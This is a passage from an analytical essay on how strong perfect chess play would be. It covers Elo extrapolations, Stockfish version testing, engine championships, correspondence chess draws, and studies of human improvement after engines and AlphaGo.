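2894 + 60 × 66.3 = 6872

The experiment found diminishing returns from deeper search, but the estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the 60th extra half-move adds as much as the first. Even a small decline in the gain per half-move would change the estimate a lot. If the first extra half-move added 66.3 points and each later one added 5 per cent less than the one before, the total gain could never exceed 1,326 points, and the rating could never exceed about 4220. With a decline of 3 per cent, the maximum rating would be about 5100.

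The estimate also depends on the length of the game. Games between engines in one large collection averaged 128 half-moves. With that length and a constant gain, the estimate rises to about 10,050. Perfect play cannot be 3,000 points stronger just because the games used for the calculation were longer, so the calculation clearly extends the straight line well beyond the range where it is meaningful.

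In *Perfect play*, Laskos estimated the rating at 4450 on the CCRL scale from his own tests with Komodo, allowing for diminishing returns. He noted that this was close to the 4400 from draw rates and thought the true figure lay between 3800 and 5000. The agreement somewhat supports his range, since one method uses draws between equal opponents and the other uses the value of extra searching. But both methods extrapolate from engines of the same period on the same scale. Lyudmil Tsvetkov, another contributor, guessed well above 6000 because he believed that programmers could make the engines' evaluations at least five times as extensive and that each addition would win more games.

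### An upper bound from lucky guesses

A different calculation is meant to put an upper limit on the rating of perfect play. It is based on a player who can always narrow the choice to three sensible moves, at least one of which keeps the game value, and then picks one at random. Over a game of 40 moves, the chance of picking a correct move every time is at least (1/3)^40, or about 8 in 10^20. If chess is a draw, each game in which this happens earns the player at least half a point, even against a perfect opponent.

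With a little rounding, this minimum score corresponds to a rating gap of 7,720 points. Carlsen is presumably stronger than the random guesser, so the guesser's rating is below his peak of 2882. Adding the gap to that peak gives an upper bound of 10,602 for perfect play. The same calculation for a player who chooses at random among all 35 or so legal moves in a typical position gives a bound of roughly 25,000.

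The bound assumes that games last 40 moves. A perfect opponent could prolong the game by avoiding early exchanges, which would give the guesser more chances to go wrong. At 64 moves, the bound is 15,217. The bound also assumes that the Elo formula holds at rating gaps where the weaker side would score once in billions of billions of games, which no rating list can test. Still, the calculation shows that perfect play must have a finite rating if every game has a maximum length, because even random moves will occasionally be good enough.

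### Perfect players who hardly ever win

All of these estimates assume that perfect play has a single rating. But many different players could avoid ever making a move that worsens the theoretical result, and some would win far more games than others.

A player with a complete 32-piece tablebase could pick at random among the moves that keep the draw. If nearly every first move draws, this player would be as likely to open with 1.a3 as with 1.e4. It would often drift into an uncomfortable position and then hold the draw by repeatedly finding the only move that saved it. Uri Blass, a contributor to the thread *Perfect play*, expected such a player to draw most of its games against Stockfish, because its moves would do nothing to make Stockfish err. A contributor to another thread, *Modern Computer Chess Theory*, argued similarly that a program that looked 100 half-moves ahead but had no positional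 judgment might start with 1.a4, because that move loses no material, and would then often draw with weaker engines.

The rating of this random perfect player would depend on its opponents. If it drew every game against engines rated 3600, its rating in that pool would be 3600. If it also drew 98 of 100 games against grandmasters rated 2700 and won the other two, its score of 0.51 would give it a rating of about 2707 in a pool of those grandmasters. It would be playing perfectly in both pools, yet Stockfish would beat the same grandmasters far more often.

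Suppose another player uses the same tablebase to rule out every move that worsens the game value, but lets Stockfish choose among the rest. This player is also perfect. It would keep posing problems in drawn positions, avoid the aimless opening moves, and win many more games against fallible opponents. It would probably have a much higher rating than the random player in any pool of people or engines.

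Laskos thought the definition problem was manageable. He expected that a simple tablebase player that did not deliberately fool around would still rate close to the extrapolated ratings if it played engines at a range of strengths. Blass's example gives a reason to doubt this, because a tablebase does not show which move in a drawn position is hardest to answer. Nobody can run the test, and the result probably depends on how often such a player would reach positions that are difficult for its opponents by chance.

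A third kind of player is willing to play a losing move when it knows that a particular engine will miss the refutation, and it can win that way. The Leela odds bots do something similar when they avoid exchanges and complicate positions that are already lost. A player who could predict a deterministic engine's every reply might repeat one winning line in every game. That player would score 100 per cent, and the Elo formula assigns no finite rating gap to a perfect score.

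A player who makes a losing move that Stockfish fails to punish could score better against Stockfish than a perfect player does, but might lose to the perfect player, who would punish the move. No single set of Elo ratings can represent both results accurately, because the Elo formula assumes that a player who is stronger against one opponent is stronger against all of them.

One way to get a more definite answer is to imagine that an opponent's move is occasionally replaced by a random legal one, and to define the best player as the one who would score most under that rule. Two drawing moves would then rarely be equal in value, because one would usually leave the opponent more ways to go wrong. This player would set problems without knowing anything about the opponent. But real opponents do not err at random, so a player who understood their habits could still do better.

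Regan's postulate avoids the need to choose among these players. He asks for the lowest score to which any opponent could hold a given engine, whether by playing perfectly or by setting traps. In *Truth From Zero?*, he says that this formulation deliberately avoids treating perfect play as a thing in itself. The minimum score exists even if no single strategy can be called the best, but finding it would require finding the opponent that does best against that engine. Matches against existing programs can show that the minimum is lower than Regan supposes, but no number of matches can prove that it isn't.

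## Whether chess engines are still getting stronger

New versions of Stockfish still beat older ones, and even the latest version makes errors that change a game's theoretical result. Engine ratings therefore don't yet mark the ceiling, which has to be estimated by extrapolation. Top engines draw with each other so consistently from the normal starting position that further improvement hardly affects their results, so testers look for progress in positions that favour one side.

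### Gains from one release to the next

The Stockfish developers announce how much each release gains in games against an earlier one. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, made an independent comparison in which Stockfish 19 played 3,000 games against each older version. Each engine ran on one processor thread and had 30 minutes per game plus five seconds per move. Pohl fixed Stockfish 19's rating at 3905 and calculated the others from it, with a margin of error of 8 or 9 points:

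| Release | Announced gain | Game pairs won for each one lost | Rating in Pohl's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | up to 50 over version 15 | up to 12 | 3811 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | up to 27 over 16 | over 2 | 3830 |
| Stockfish 17 | up to 46 over 16 | up to 4.5 | 3846 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | up to 20 over 17 | close to 2 | 3857 |
| Stockfish 18 | up to 46 over 17 | 4 | 3875 |
| Stockfish 19 | up to 44 over 18 | more than 3 | 3905 |

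The announced gains from version 16 to 17, 17 to 18 and 18 to 19 add up to 136 points. Pohl measured a gain of 94 points over the same period, June 2023 to September 2026, or about 30 points a year. The announced figures are maximums, so a smaller gain in another test is not surprising.

The rating gains show no clear slowdown. Pohl measured three steps of 35, 29 and 30 points, and the last took only about seven months. The ratio of pairs won to pairs lost has fallen since Stockfish 16, but it also depends on the openings. In December 2025, Pohl wrote in the forum thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025) that he feared progress would soon stall again. His measurements show no stall up to the release of Stockfish 19. The best development version he has tested since is 9 points stronger, barely outside the margin of error.

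Because Pohl's engines all ran on the same hardware, the whole gain comes from better software. The neural network in Stockfish 18 takes information about which pieces are under threat as input, and the one in Stockfish 19 also takes information about pairs of pawns. According to the Stockfish developers, someone who upgraded from version 14 to 17 could analyze games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. A sixfold speedup is equivalent to about two and a half doublings of thinking time.

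### Why testers start from unbalanced openings

Frequent draws make a difference in strength hard to measure. In each of these invented 100-game matches, the stronger engine wins four times as often as it loses:

| Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 | 241 |
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 0.65 | 108 |
| 4 | 95 | 1 | 0.515 | 10 |

If 95 of 100 games are drawn, an engine that wins the other five leads by only 17 rating points. A small gap also takes more games to detect. To be reasonably sure which engine is stronger takes about 20 games at the rates in the second row, but about 220 at those in the last row.

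H. G. Muller gives a more extreme example in the thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*. One engine wins 9.9 per cent of games, loses 0.1 per cent and draws the rest. It wins 99 times as often as it loses, yet the Elo formula puts it only 34 points ahead of its opponent. Muller considers such a small number very misleading.

Testers get around this by starting from openings that give White a large advantage and playing each opening twice, with the engines switching sides. The ideal opening is on the border between a draw and a win, at about +1.00 on Stockfish's scale. According to a contributor to the Lichess thread *ELO rating*, even openings at +0.80 would almost always produce two draws.

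The openings in Pohl's games strongly favour White. Of the 27,000 games, White won 9,847, Black won 39, and the other 63 per cent were draws.

A rating gain measured this way does not carry over to normal chess. Stockfish 19 scored 63 per cent against Stockfish 16 from Pohl's openings, but from the normal starting position the two would probably draw nearly every game, and the gap would shrink to a few points. The newer engine handles difficult positions better, but its 94-point gain does not imply that the rating of perfect play is at least 94 points higher than it seemed in 2023.

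### The championship finals

All of Pohl's ratings in the table come from games between versions of one engine, and a new version could be unusually good at beating its predecessors. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) tests Stockfish against other teams' engines. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat Reckless, a relative newcomer, by 59 to 41 in the Season 29 final, which ended in April 2026. Stockfish had faced Leela Chess Zero in the previous six finals.

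| Final ended | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| October 2019 | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 |
| August 2021 | Leela | 19 | 74 | 7 |
| April 2023 | Leela | 20 | 64 | 16 |
| January 2025 | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 |
| September 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| April 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

The number of draws fell by more than half between 2019 and 2026, although the engines became stronger, most likely because the organizers chose more unbalanced openings. Both engines won more games, as expected if White had a larger advantage. Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark* lists one pair of Season 29 games in which each engine won with White from the same opening. In *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*, Kovaci had eight engines play blitz games from the Season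 29 openings. After 936 games, White had won 44 per cent and Black 2 per cent.

The draw count therefore cannot show how close engines are to perfect play. The score is also an imprecise measure of strength, because 100 games are few for engines so close in strength. Stockfish's 57–43 win over Leela in Season 26 corresponds to a gap of 49 rating points, and Leela Chess Zero gives a margin of error of the same size. Uski (2026) pointed out in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* that Leela scored 50 per cent against Stockfish in the Season 29 qualifying division but still missed the final. Another contributor replied that the division had too few games to show much.

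The organizers think engines across the field are still improving. After Season 28, Chessdom described each season's Stockfish as noticeably stronger than the one before and counted at least six engines that could compete for a place in the next final, up from the usual three.

### Proof that engines still make errors

Playing each opening twice can also prove that an engine made an error, even if nobody knows the opening's theoretical result. Suppose engine A beats engine B with White and draws with Black. If the opening is a theoretical draw, B made an error in the game it lost. If it is a theoretical win for White, B made an error in the game it drew as White. A contributor to *ELO rating* used this argument to show that engines still have room to improve.

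The argument works for any lost pair, because a perfect player would score at least one point out of two. An engine that scores less must have made at least one error that changed the game value.

Pohl's results imply a minimum number of lost pairs. Stockfish 18 scored 45.8 per cent in its 1,500 pairs against Stockfish 19, which is 126 points short of an even score. A 1.5–0.5 loss leaves it half a point short, so it would take 252 such losses to produce that deficit. A 2–0 loss leaves it a full point short, but it requires a win with Black, and Black won only 39 games in the entire test. Stockfish 18 must therefore have lost at least 213 pairs, or about 14 per cent. For Stockfish 16, the same calculation gives a minimum of about half of all pairs.

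Stockfish 19 also makes such errors, since it lost some pairs to Stockfish 18, though it won more than three times as many. Every version probably makes more errors than its lost pairs indicate, because a pair can end level if both engines err.

These errors occur in positions close to the border between a win and a draw, where a small inaccuracy can change the result. In a level position, the same inaccuracy would usually still lead to a draw.

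### Fortresses and endgames

Some engine errors involve fortresses, positions in which the side with less material has a defence that the opponent cannot break through. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes the April 2025 game in which Stockfish evaluated its position against Leela as practically certain to win. Stockfish had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, as well as an attack on the king. On move 47 Leela gave up its queen, after which Stockfish's queen and rooks had no way into Leela's position. Stockfish later sacrificed material to try to break through, but the game ended in a draw after 132 moves, though Stockfish won the match.

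Misjudging a fortress does not always change the result with best play. If the position was already drawn, Stockfish lost nothing by evaluating it as winning. The error matters when an engine has a win but chooses a line that lets the opponent build a fortress, or when it rejects a defence because its search does not detect the resulting fortress.

A reader of *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* suggested that this weakness has lasted because fortresses are rare. Every change to Stockfish has to pass a series of test games in which the engine plays itself, and recognizing fortresses would gain too few points in these games to justify the added complexity. The reader thought it would be fairly easy to build a slightly weaker Stockfish without the problem. The developers have since made some progress, and in the Stockfish 18 announcement they describe its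 evaluation of fortresses as "significantly better".

Engines probably don't lose most of their points in simple endgames. Seven-piece tablebases would correct every error in positions with seven or fewer pieces, yet a contributor to *ELO rating* puts the gain for Stockfish at less than 5 rating points, even from unbalanced openings. Another contributor expected eight-piece tablebases to help much more, because the two sides cannot have equal material with seven pieces on the board. The first replied that this was speculation, and that the benefit of tablebases had almost disappeared as engines improved. If the small figure is right, most of the remaining errors that matter happen earlier in the game, in positions that tablebases don't cover.

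### What more thinking time gains

An engine that played perfectly would gain nothing from more time. In the 2013 Houdini experiment, an extra half-move of search near depth 20 still added about 66 rating points. More recent tests have doubled the thinking time instead. rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* gives the results when engines with two seconds played copies of themselves with one second:

| Engine | Score with double time | Draws | Rating gain |
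|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 55.4% | 84.1% | 38 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 57.4% | 75.8% | 52 |
| Dragon 2.0 | 59.8% | 73.4% | 68 |

In the tests, the strongest engine gained the least from extra thinking time, and each doubling of that time added fewer rating points than the one before. These results suggest that an up-to-date Stockfish with several minutes per move would gain little rating from another doubling.

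But part of the decline comes from a higher draw rate. The scores and draws in the table imply that Stockfish 14 with double time won about 13 per cent of its games and lost about 2.5 per cent, a ratio of five to one. The ratio was about four to one for Dragon 2.5 and between six and seven to one for Dragon 2.0. The extra second therefore gave Stockfish about as large an advantage in decisive games as it gave the weaker engines, but fewer of Stockfish's games were decisive.

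In the 2016 thread *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos extrapolated from Komodo's games against itself to predict that at a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800, doubling the thinking time would gain nothing and every game would be a draw. Stockfish 17.1 is in that range on CCRL's 2026 blitz list, and the list's leading engines still win some games. This is not a fair test of the prediction, because blitz games against varied opponents produce more wins than an engine's games against itself, and the rating scale may have shifted since 2016.

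### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players can use far more time than any engine tournament allows. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them consult engines, and its standard time limit is 50 days for every ten moves, an average of five days per move. That is nearly 18 doublings from two seconds per move, although players don't run their engines continuously on every game.

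Wins have become rare in the world championship finals of correspondence chess. In ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, the winner, Marjan Šemrl, won six of his 16 games and drew the rest. In ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, which began in 2015, even a player who scored 6.5 points lost only three games. Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship with only two more wins than losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) admits that one of his wins came from a clerical error.

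A contributor to *ELO rating* reports 126 draws and no decisive games in the 33rd championship, which began in 2022. This total needs confirmation. If the final had 17 players, as the 24th and 29th did, it should have had 136 games, so ten may have been unfinished or missing from the count. ICCF's *World Championship 33 Final* records a 56-move draw between Olaf Hesse and Valery Aleksandrov, which fits the claim but is only one game. The same contributor counted 13 draws and no decisive games early in the 34th championship, which began in 2024.

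Decisive games still occur at lower levels, but some of them are weak evidence about the engines. The contributor counted 136 draws and one decisive game in the 2024 Candidates tournament, and the loser of that game played a move outside the engine's top five. In a game from a qualifying event, the loser made a blunder that even a weak engine would have caught almost immediately. In the 32nd championship, one player lost an unusual number of games. A reader of *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of them with Stockfish and found the final positions even, which suggests that the player lost for reasons other than the position.

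### Perfect play or shared blind spots

One contributor to *ELO rating* concluded that the finalists had reached perfect play. The apparent lack of wins supports this, because the players have strong reasons to seek wins and months to find them.

The other explanation is that the finalists all use much the same engines and so miss the same things. If one player's move turned a drawn position into a lost one and neither player's engine detected it, the opponent might make a mistake that returned the position to a draw without anyone noticing.

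Edwards gives an example of such a blind spot from before neural-network engines became dominant. In a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence, a 2014 opening book recommended that White castle on move 21. Engines of the time also favoured castling because it left White a pawn ahead, although the resulting endgame was a dead draw. Edwards instead moved a rook and reached an endgame, well beyond what the engines could calculate, that he judged to be winning, and he won the game. Neither a player relying on the engines nor an opponent using them to check the result would have seen this chance.

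Edwards thinks such opportunities have nearly disappeared. In the 32nd final he tried to beat Sergey Osipov with a slow plan that was too long for the engines to calculate to the end. It took him dozens of moves to provoke one of the pawn advances he wanted. He believed he could force the next one, but not before the fifty-move rule made the game a draw, so he chose another plan. The game still ended in a draw.

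Using both Stockfish and Leela reduces the risk of a shared blind spot, but less than it seems. Stockfish's developers trained Stockfish 18's networks on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela, and used a strong Leela network to re-evaluate the training positions for Stockfish 19. The two programs still search differently, and the fortress game shows that they can disagree sharply. But if Leela's network consistently misjudges some type of position, Stockfish may have learned the same mistake.

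The first explanation is more likely for most of these games. Only a large error loses from a level position, and two players with strong engines would have to overlook it for days. Future engines, especially any trained without Leela's evaluations, can test this by searching the drawn games for missed wins. If they find none, the finalists probably played perfectly in those games.

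## Whether human players can still improve

Engines are still getting stronger, so even they don't yet play perfectly, and no person is likely to. But the best players may be close to the best a person can play in a few hours at the board. That depends on whether their moves have kept improving and how much they can still learn from machines.

### Move quality since 1890

Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run*, used chess to study how mental performance changes with age. They compared more than 1.6 million moves with the choices of Stockfish 8. The moves came from over 24,000 professional games played between 1890 and 2014 by world champions and their opponents.

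Players improved quickly until their early twenties, peaked at about 35 and declined slightly after 45. According to the World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit* (2020), players born after the 1970s scored about 8 per cent higher than those born around the 1870s. Scimex, a science news service, reports that players under 20 gained the most and that performance rose fastest in the 1990s, when engines became common on home computers.

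The economists link the rise to digital technology and attribute it more to differences between generations than to changes that helped players of all ages at once. This would make sense if engines help people most while they are still learning. But the timing alone does not prove that engines were the cause, since later generations had also played more professional games than earlier ones. The effects of age, birth year and calendar year are also hard to separate, because any two of them determine the third.

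In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) studied a wider group over a shorter period. They took the 20 highest-rated players of each year from 1985 to 2021, along with the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65, and used Stockfish 16 to analyse 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents. The overall top 20 played at a steady level until the mid-1990s, improved until the early 2010s and then levelled off. The juniors improved suddenly around 1999.

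The two studies disagree about how much the share of engine moves rose. Bilalić and colleagues read the economists' results as an increase of over 8 per cent between about 1995 and 2010 alone. The top 20 players in their own study gained only about 2 per cent in that time. They suggest that the results may differ because the economists focused on champions and their opponents.

Bilalić and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the top 20 rose as the best available engine got stronger, with a correlation of 0.75. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two quantities that rise over the same decades will be correlated. The researchers call their evidence for the effect of engines in the 1990s largely circumstantial.

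They cite a comparison closer to an experiment. In the 1980s, West German players could buy chess computers but Soviet players could not, and the West Germans improved more. Only players weaker than the computers benefited, which may explain why the world's best started to improve only when engines approached their level in the late 1990s.

Chess players now reach a high level at a younger age. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, and his record lasted until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months, and over the next two decades it fell by only three more months. Computers and the internet made learning faster, but players who become grandmasters younger are not necessarily stronger as adults.

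### How much of the rise is memory

Both studies tried to exclude memorized openings. Nautilus' *Scientists analyzed 24000 chess matches to understand cognition* reports that the economists left out "book moves". Bilalić and colleagues dropped the first ten moves of every game. Neither method removes all preparation, because a line a player has worked out at home with an engine is not in any book and can run well past move ten.

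A small increase in preparation could account for the whole rise in the top 20's match rate. Suppose a game has 30 counted moves, and a player matches the engine on 90 per cent of remembered moves and 50 per cent of the others. Each additional remembered move then adds 0.4 matches per game. A rise of 2 percentage points is 0.6 matches per game, which would take one or two more remembered moves. A rise of 8 points would take six.

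Engine preparation cannot explain the improvement before the 1980s, although books and published games helped each generation learn from the last. It also does not easily explain why the top juniors improved so suddenly, unless their preparation deepened much faster than that of older players. To settle the question, researchers would need to count only the moves made after both players had run out of prepared moves, but game records do not show when that happens. Thinking times could help, because players usually make remembered moves quickly.

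### What a rating has meant over the decades

Ratings would offer a simpler way to compare eras if a given number had always stood for the same quality of play. Regan and Haworth tested this in 2011 and concluded that there had been little or no rating inflation. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, refined the test. They took games between players with nearly equal ratings from three periods and estimated a rating from the moves alone, using a scale fitted to the most recent games:

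| FIDE rating | Estimate, 1976–79 | Estimate, 1991–94 | Estimate, 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | – | 2630 | 2690 |
| 2600 | 2647 | 2639 | 2611 |
| 2500 | 2559 | 2482 | 2510 |
| 2400 | 2397 | 2396 | 2422 |
| 2300 | 2277 | 2237 | 2293 |

If ratings had inflated, the older players would have made better moves than recent players with the same rating. The 1970s estimates are higher than the recent ones by 36 points in the 2600 row and 49 points in the 2500 row, but lower in the other two rows. The last digit of each estimate is not significant, so the data rule out large inflation, but grandmasters' ratings could still have inflated by a few dozen points.

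If a given rating still represents the same strength as it did in the past, growth in the number of highly rated players reflects a real improvement in play. In 1981 Anatoly Karpov had the highest rating in the world, 2695. Thirty years later, 45 players had ratings of 2700 or more, and the three researchers concluded that these players' moves were at least as good as Karpov's in his prime.

One objection is that Karpov might have played 50 to 100 rating points better with modern databases and opening books. The researchers reply that they measure the quality of the moves, regardless of their source. That answers whether modern players deserve their ratings, but not whether people have become better at finding moves for themselves. If modern preparation is worth 50 to 100 points, a 2700 player today may be no better at the board than a 2600 to 2650 player of the 1970s.

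Because the method needs only the moves, it also works for games played before FIDE had ratings:

| Players or event | Rating estimated from the moves |
|---|---|
| Paul Morphy, 59 most important games | 2344 |
| Wilhelm Steinitz, 1871–82 | 2320 |
| Cambridge Springs 1904, top nine | 2443 |
| St. Petersburg 1914, final stage | 2575 |
| New York 1927 | 2580 |
| The Hague 1948 | 2639 |
| Curaçao 1962 | 2536 |
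| Linares 1993 | 2521 |
| Linares 1994 | 2517 |
| Average of eleven elite events, 2006–10 | about 2730 |

These figures look more like two periods of improvement, separated by about eighty years with little change, than the steady progression Regan and colleagues describe. The second period came after 1994, which agrees with Bilalić and colleagues' findings. However, estimates from single events are unreliable. At Linares, Karpov's estimated rating rose from 2569 in 1993 to 2917 in 1994, while Garry Kasparov's fell from 2813 to 2481. Home preparation also raises the recent figures, since the method skips only the first eight turns.

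### Top ratings since 2014

In 1985 the highest-rated player was Kasparov, at 2720. The top player's rating rose by about 160 points over the next three decades, reaching 2882 with Magnus Carlsen in 2014, which is still the record. Carlsen was rated 2853 at his 2016 title match, and Bilalić and colleagues give 2851 in their 2024 paper.

This does not show that players have stopped improving. If all the leading players improved equally, they would score the same against one another as before and their ratings would hardly change. Carlsen's peak rating in 2014 reflects both how well he played and how far ahead of his rivals he was.

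The pool of rated players has also changed. According to ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, FIDE once listed men only if they were rated at least 2205. After 1993 it lowered the minimum in steps to 1000, and the 2024 adjustment raised it again. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* warns that lower thresholds and underrated young players distort comparisons between generations.

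Underrated opponents can lower top players' ratings. Suppose a 2700 player keeps meeting young opponents who are rated 2500 but play at 2600. The Elo formula predicts an average score of 0.76, but the player will average only 0.64. FIDE multiplies the difference by ten for established top players, so without playing any worse, the player loses about 1.2 rating points per game at first and about 25 points in 25 games. That loss is close to the difference between Carlsen's peak rating and his later ratings.

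The quality of the moves is better evidence, and it also stopped rising in the early 2010s. The top 20 played worse in 2020 and 2021, which Bilalić and colleagues suggest may be due to faster time limits and the pandemic. *Cognitive Performance in the Home Office* (Künn, Seel and Zegners, 2020) found that the same professionals played worse online than at the board. Those two years are therefore a poor guide to players' ability, but the levelling-off started well before the pandemic.

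Neural-network engines have not yet ended the plateau. Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero in 2019 and said it had changed his style. From July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 slow games without a loss, winning 42 and drawing 83. Yet by Stockfish 16's standards, he played slightly less well in 2018 and 2019 than in 2012 and 2013.

He may still have become harder to beat. He began to sacrifice material more often for long-term activity, and if the resulting positions reduced his opponents' accuracy more than his own, his results would improve even though he did not play more accurately.

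### Time, calculation and fatigue

A player who had reached the limit of human understanding might still play better with more time. Regan compared slow and rapid chess in Carlsen's 2016 title match against Sergey Karjakin. The twelve slow games ended 6–6, and Carlsen won the rapid tiebreak 3–1, with 25 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. Regan's *Magnus and the Turkey Grinder* (2016) gives these estimates from the moves alone:

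| Player | Slow games | Rapid games |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsen | 2835 ± 135 | 2835 ± 250 |
| Karjakin | 2890 ± 125 | 2315 ± 340 |
| Both together | 2865 ± 90 | 2575 ± 215 |

Carlsen appears to have played as well in the rapid games as in the slow ones, but four games are too few to show that. In an earlier series of elite tournaments with similar rapid time limits, Regan found a drop of slightly over 200 rating points. A drop of that size from Carlsen's rating would have put him at about 2650, well within the margin of error of the four-game estimate. When Regan analyzed the games with Komodo, Carlsen's estimated rating fell from 2765 in the slow games to 2675 in the rapid ones.

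If a rapid game allows about a quarter of the thinking time of a slow one, a 200-point drop from slow to rapid play means that each doubling of the time is worth about 100 points to a grandmaster. A further doubling would probably add less, and players would get more tired, but the gain is unlikely to be zero. In the study by Zegners and colleagues, players who had an extra hour on the clock made better moves even in slow games. People could play better chess without learning anything new if tournaments gave them more time.

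The effect is visible within individual slow games, where players traditionally have to complete 40 moves before they receive more time. Regan, Macieja and Haworth found that the average error rises sharply as move 40 approaches, then drops back to its earlier level after move 41. If fatigue were the main cause, errors would stay high, because players are no less tired at move 42 than at move 39. The positions also change after move 40, but a sharp drop at exactly this point is hard to explain except by the clock.

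Drugs meant to improve thinking may help chess players mainly by changing how they use their time. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* discusses an experiment in which amateurs who took such drugs thought longer between moves 11 and 25 than those who took a placebo. The benefit seemed to come from this extra thinking time, and there was no sign of better memory or planning. No comparable experiment exists for elite professionals.

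Fatigue matters more in very long games and over a whole match, but none of these studies isolates its effect. The age curve gives only a rough idea of how much it matters. Players keep gaining experience after 35, so the slight decline after 45 suggests that something else, perhaps slower calculation or less stamina, eventually outweighs the benefit of experience.

Even with more time, a grandmaster cannot examine millions of positions, and so relies on general principles to choose the few moves to consider. These principles save time but sometimes lead the player to overlook the best move. People would play better without calculating more if they learned new principles or got better at judging when to ignore the old ones. Researchers have tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero.

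### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so human habits did not limit it. The researchers searched its neural network's internal activity for simple patterns that were associated with particular plans. They kept only patterns that contained information absent from human games and that helped a second AI system choose AlphaZero's moves. They called these patterns concepts and collected chess positions to illustrate each one.

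Four grandmasters took part, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's move and main lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

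| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All four grandmasters improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Without the first grandmaster, the other three went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to solving 19, which could easily be chance.

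In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to that square. The weakness made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Grandmasters know this way of provoking a weakness, but the plan behind it was unusual. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

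The study had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned that the right answer was usually a quiet and slightly odd move. Knowing this would help more in a test of this kind than in a game, where nobody tells a player that such a move exists. But the scoring may have missed some learning, because the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose another.

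Schut and colleagues found promising signs that elite players can understand some of AlphaZero's plans after a few examples. But they did not test the players again later or examine their tournament games, so the results are not evidence of lasting improvement in their play.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Stronger evidence comes from Go, where superhuman programs arrived suddenly. AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other very strong programs followed by 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, covering only the first 60 moves of each game. It used the Go program KataGo to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice.

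Decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. The researchers also identified the move in each game that first departed from every earlier game in the collection. After the strong programs arrived, these new moves improved by about 1.1 percentage points of winning chances, compared with 0.6 points for other moves. New moves had previously been about 0.6 points worse than the rest, so the gap almost closed. Even 0.6 points per move adds up to about 18 points over a player's first 30 moves.

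Shin and colleagues tested whether memory could explain the rise. Moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, about 60 per cent of the total, also improved. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99 per cent of games had reached a new sequence by move 21.

These tests make pure memorization unlikely, but they do not rule out a large role for it. The researchers conclude only that memorization cannot be the whole explanation. A player may have learned a move from another program even if it differs from KataGo's first choice. Go players also memorize standard sequences for single corners, so parts of a position can be familiar even when the whole is new.

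Other Go studies summarized by Bilalić and colleagues support the view that the programs caused the improvement. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Another study found that the gains levelled off at about 2 percentage points in less than two years. The improvement therefore lasted longer than a brief fashion for new openings would, but it looks more like a one-time gain than continuing progress.

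Chess players are unlikely to improve as much as Go players did after AlphaGo. Earlier Go programs were far weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo suddenly gave professionals a much stronger player to learn from. Chess players had been training with superhuman engines since the mid-2000s, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the new neural-network engines added less than 30 rating points to a lead of about 700 over human players.

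## What chess can show about machines far beyond human ability

Chess comes up often in arguments about how far machines could surpass human thinking. Some people infer that there is little room for machines to surpass the best people, because grandmasters already find most of an engine's moves and each further improvement matters less. Others infer that there is a lot of room, because engines overtook the world's best players about twenty years ago and have kept getting stronger. Both groups reason from the quality of moves to results in chess, and then from chess to everything else.

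### The argument from diminishing returns

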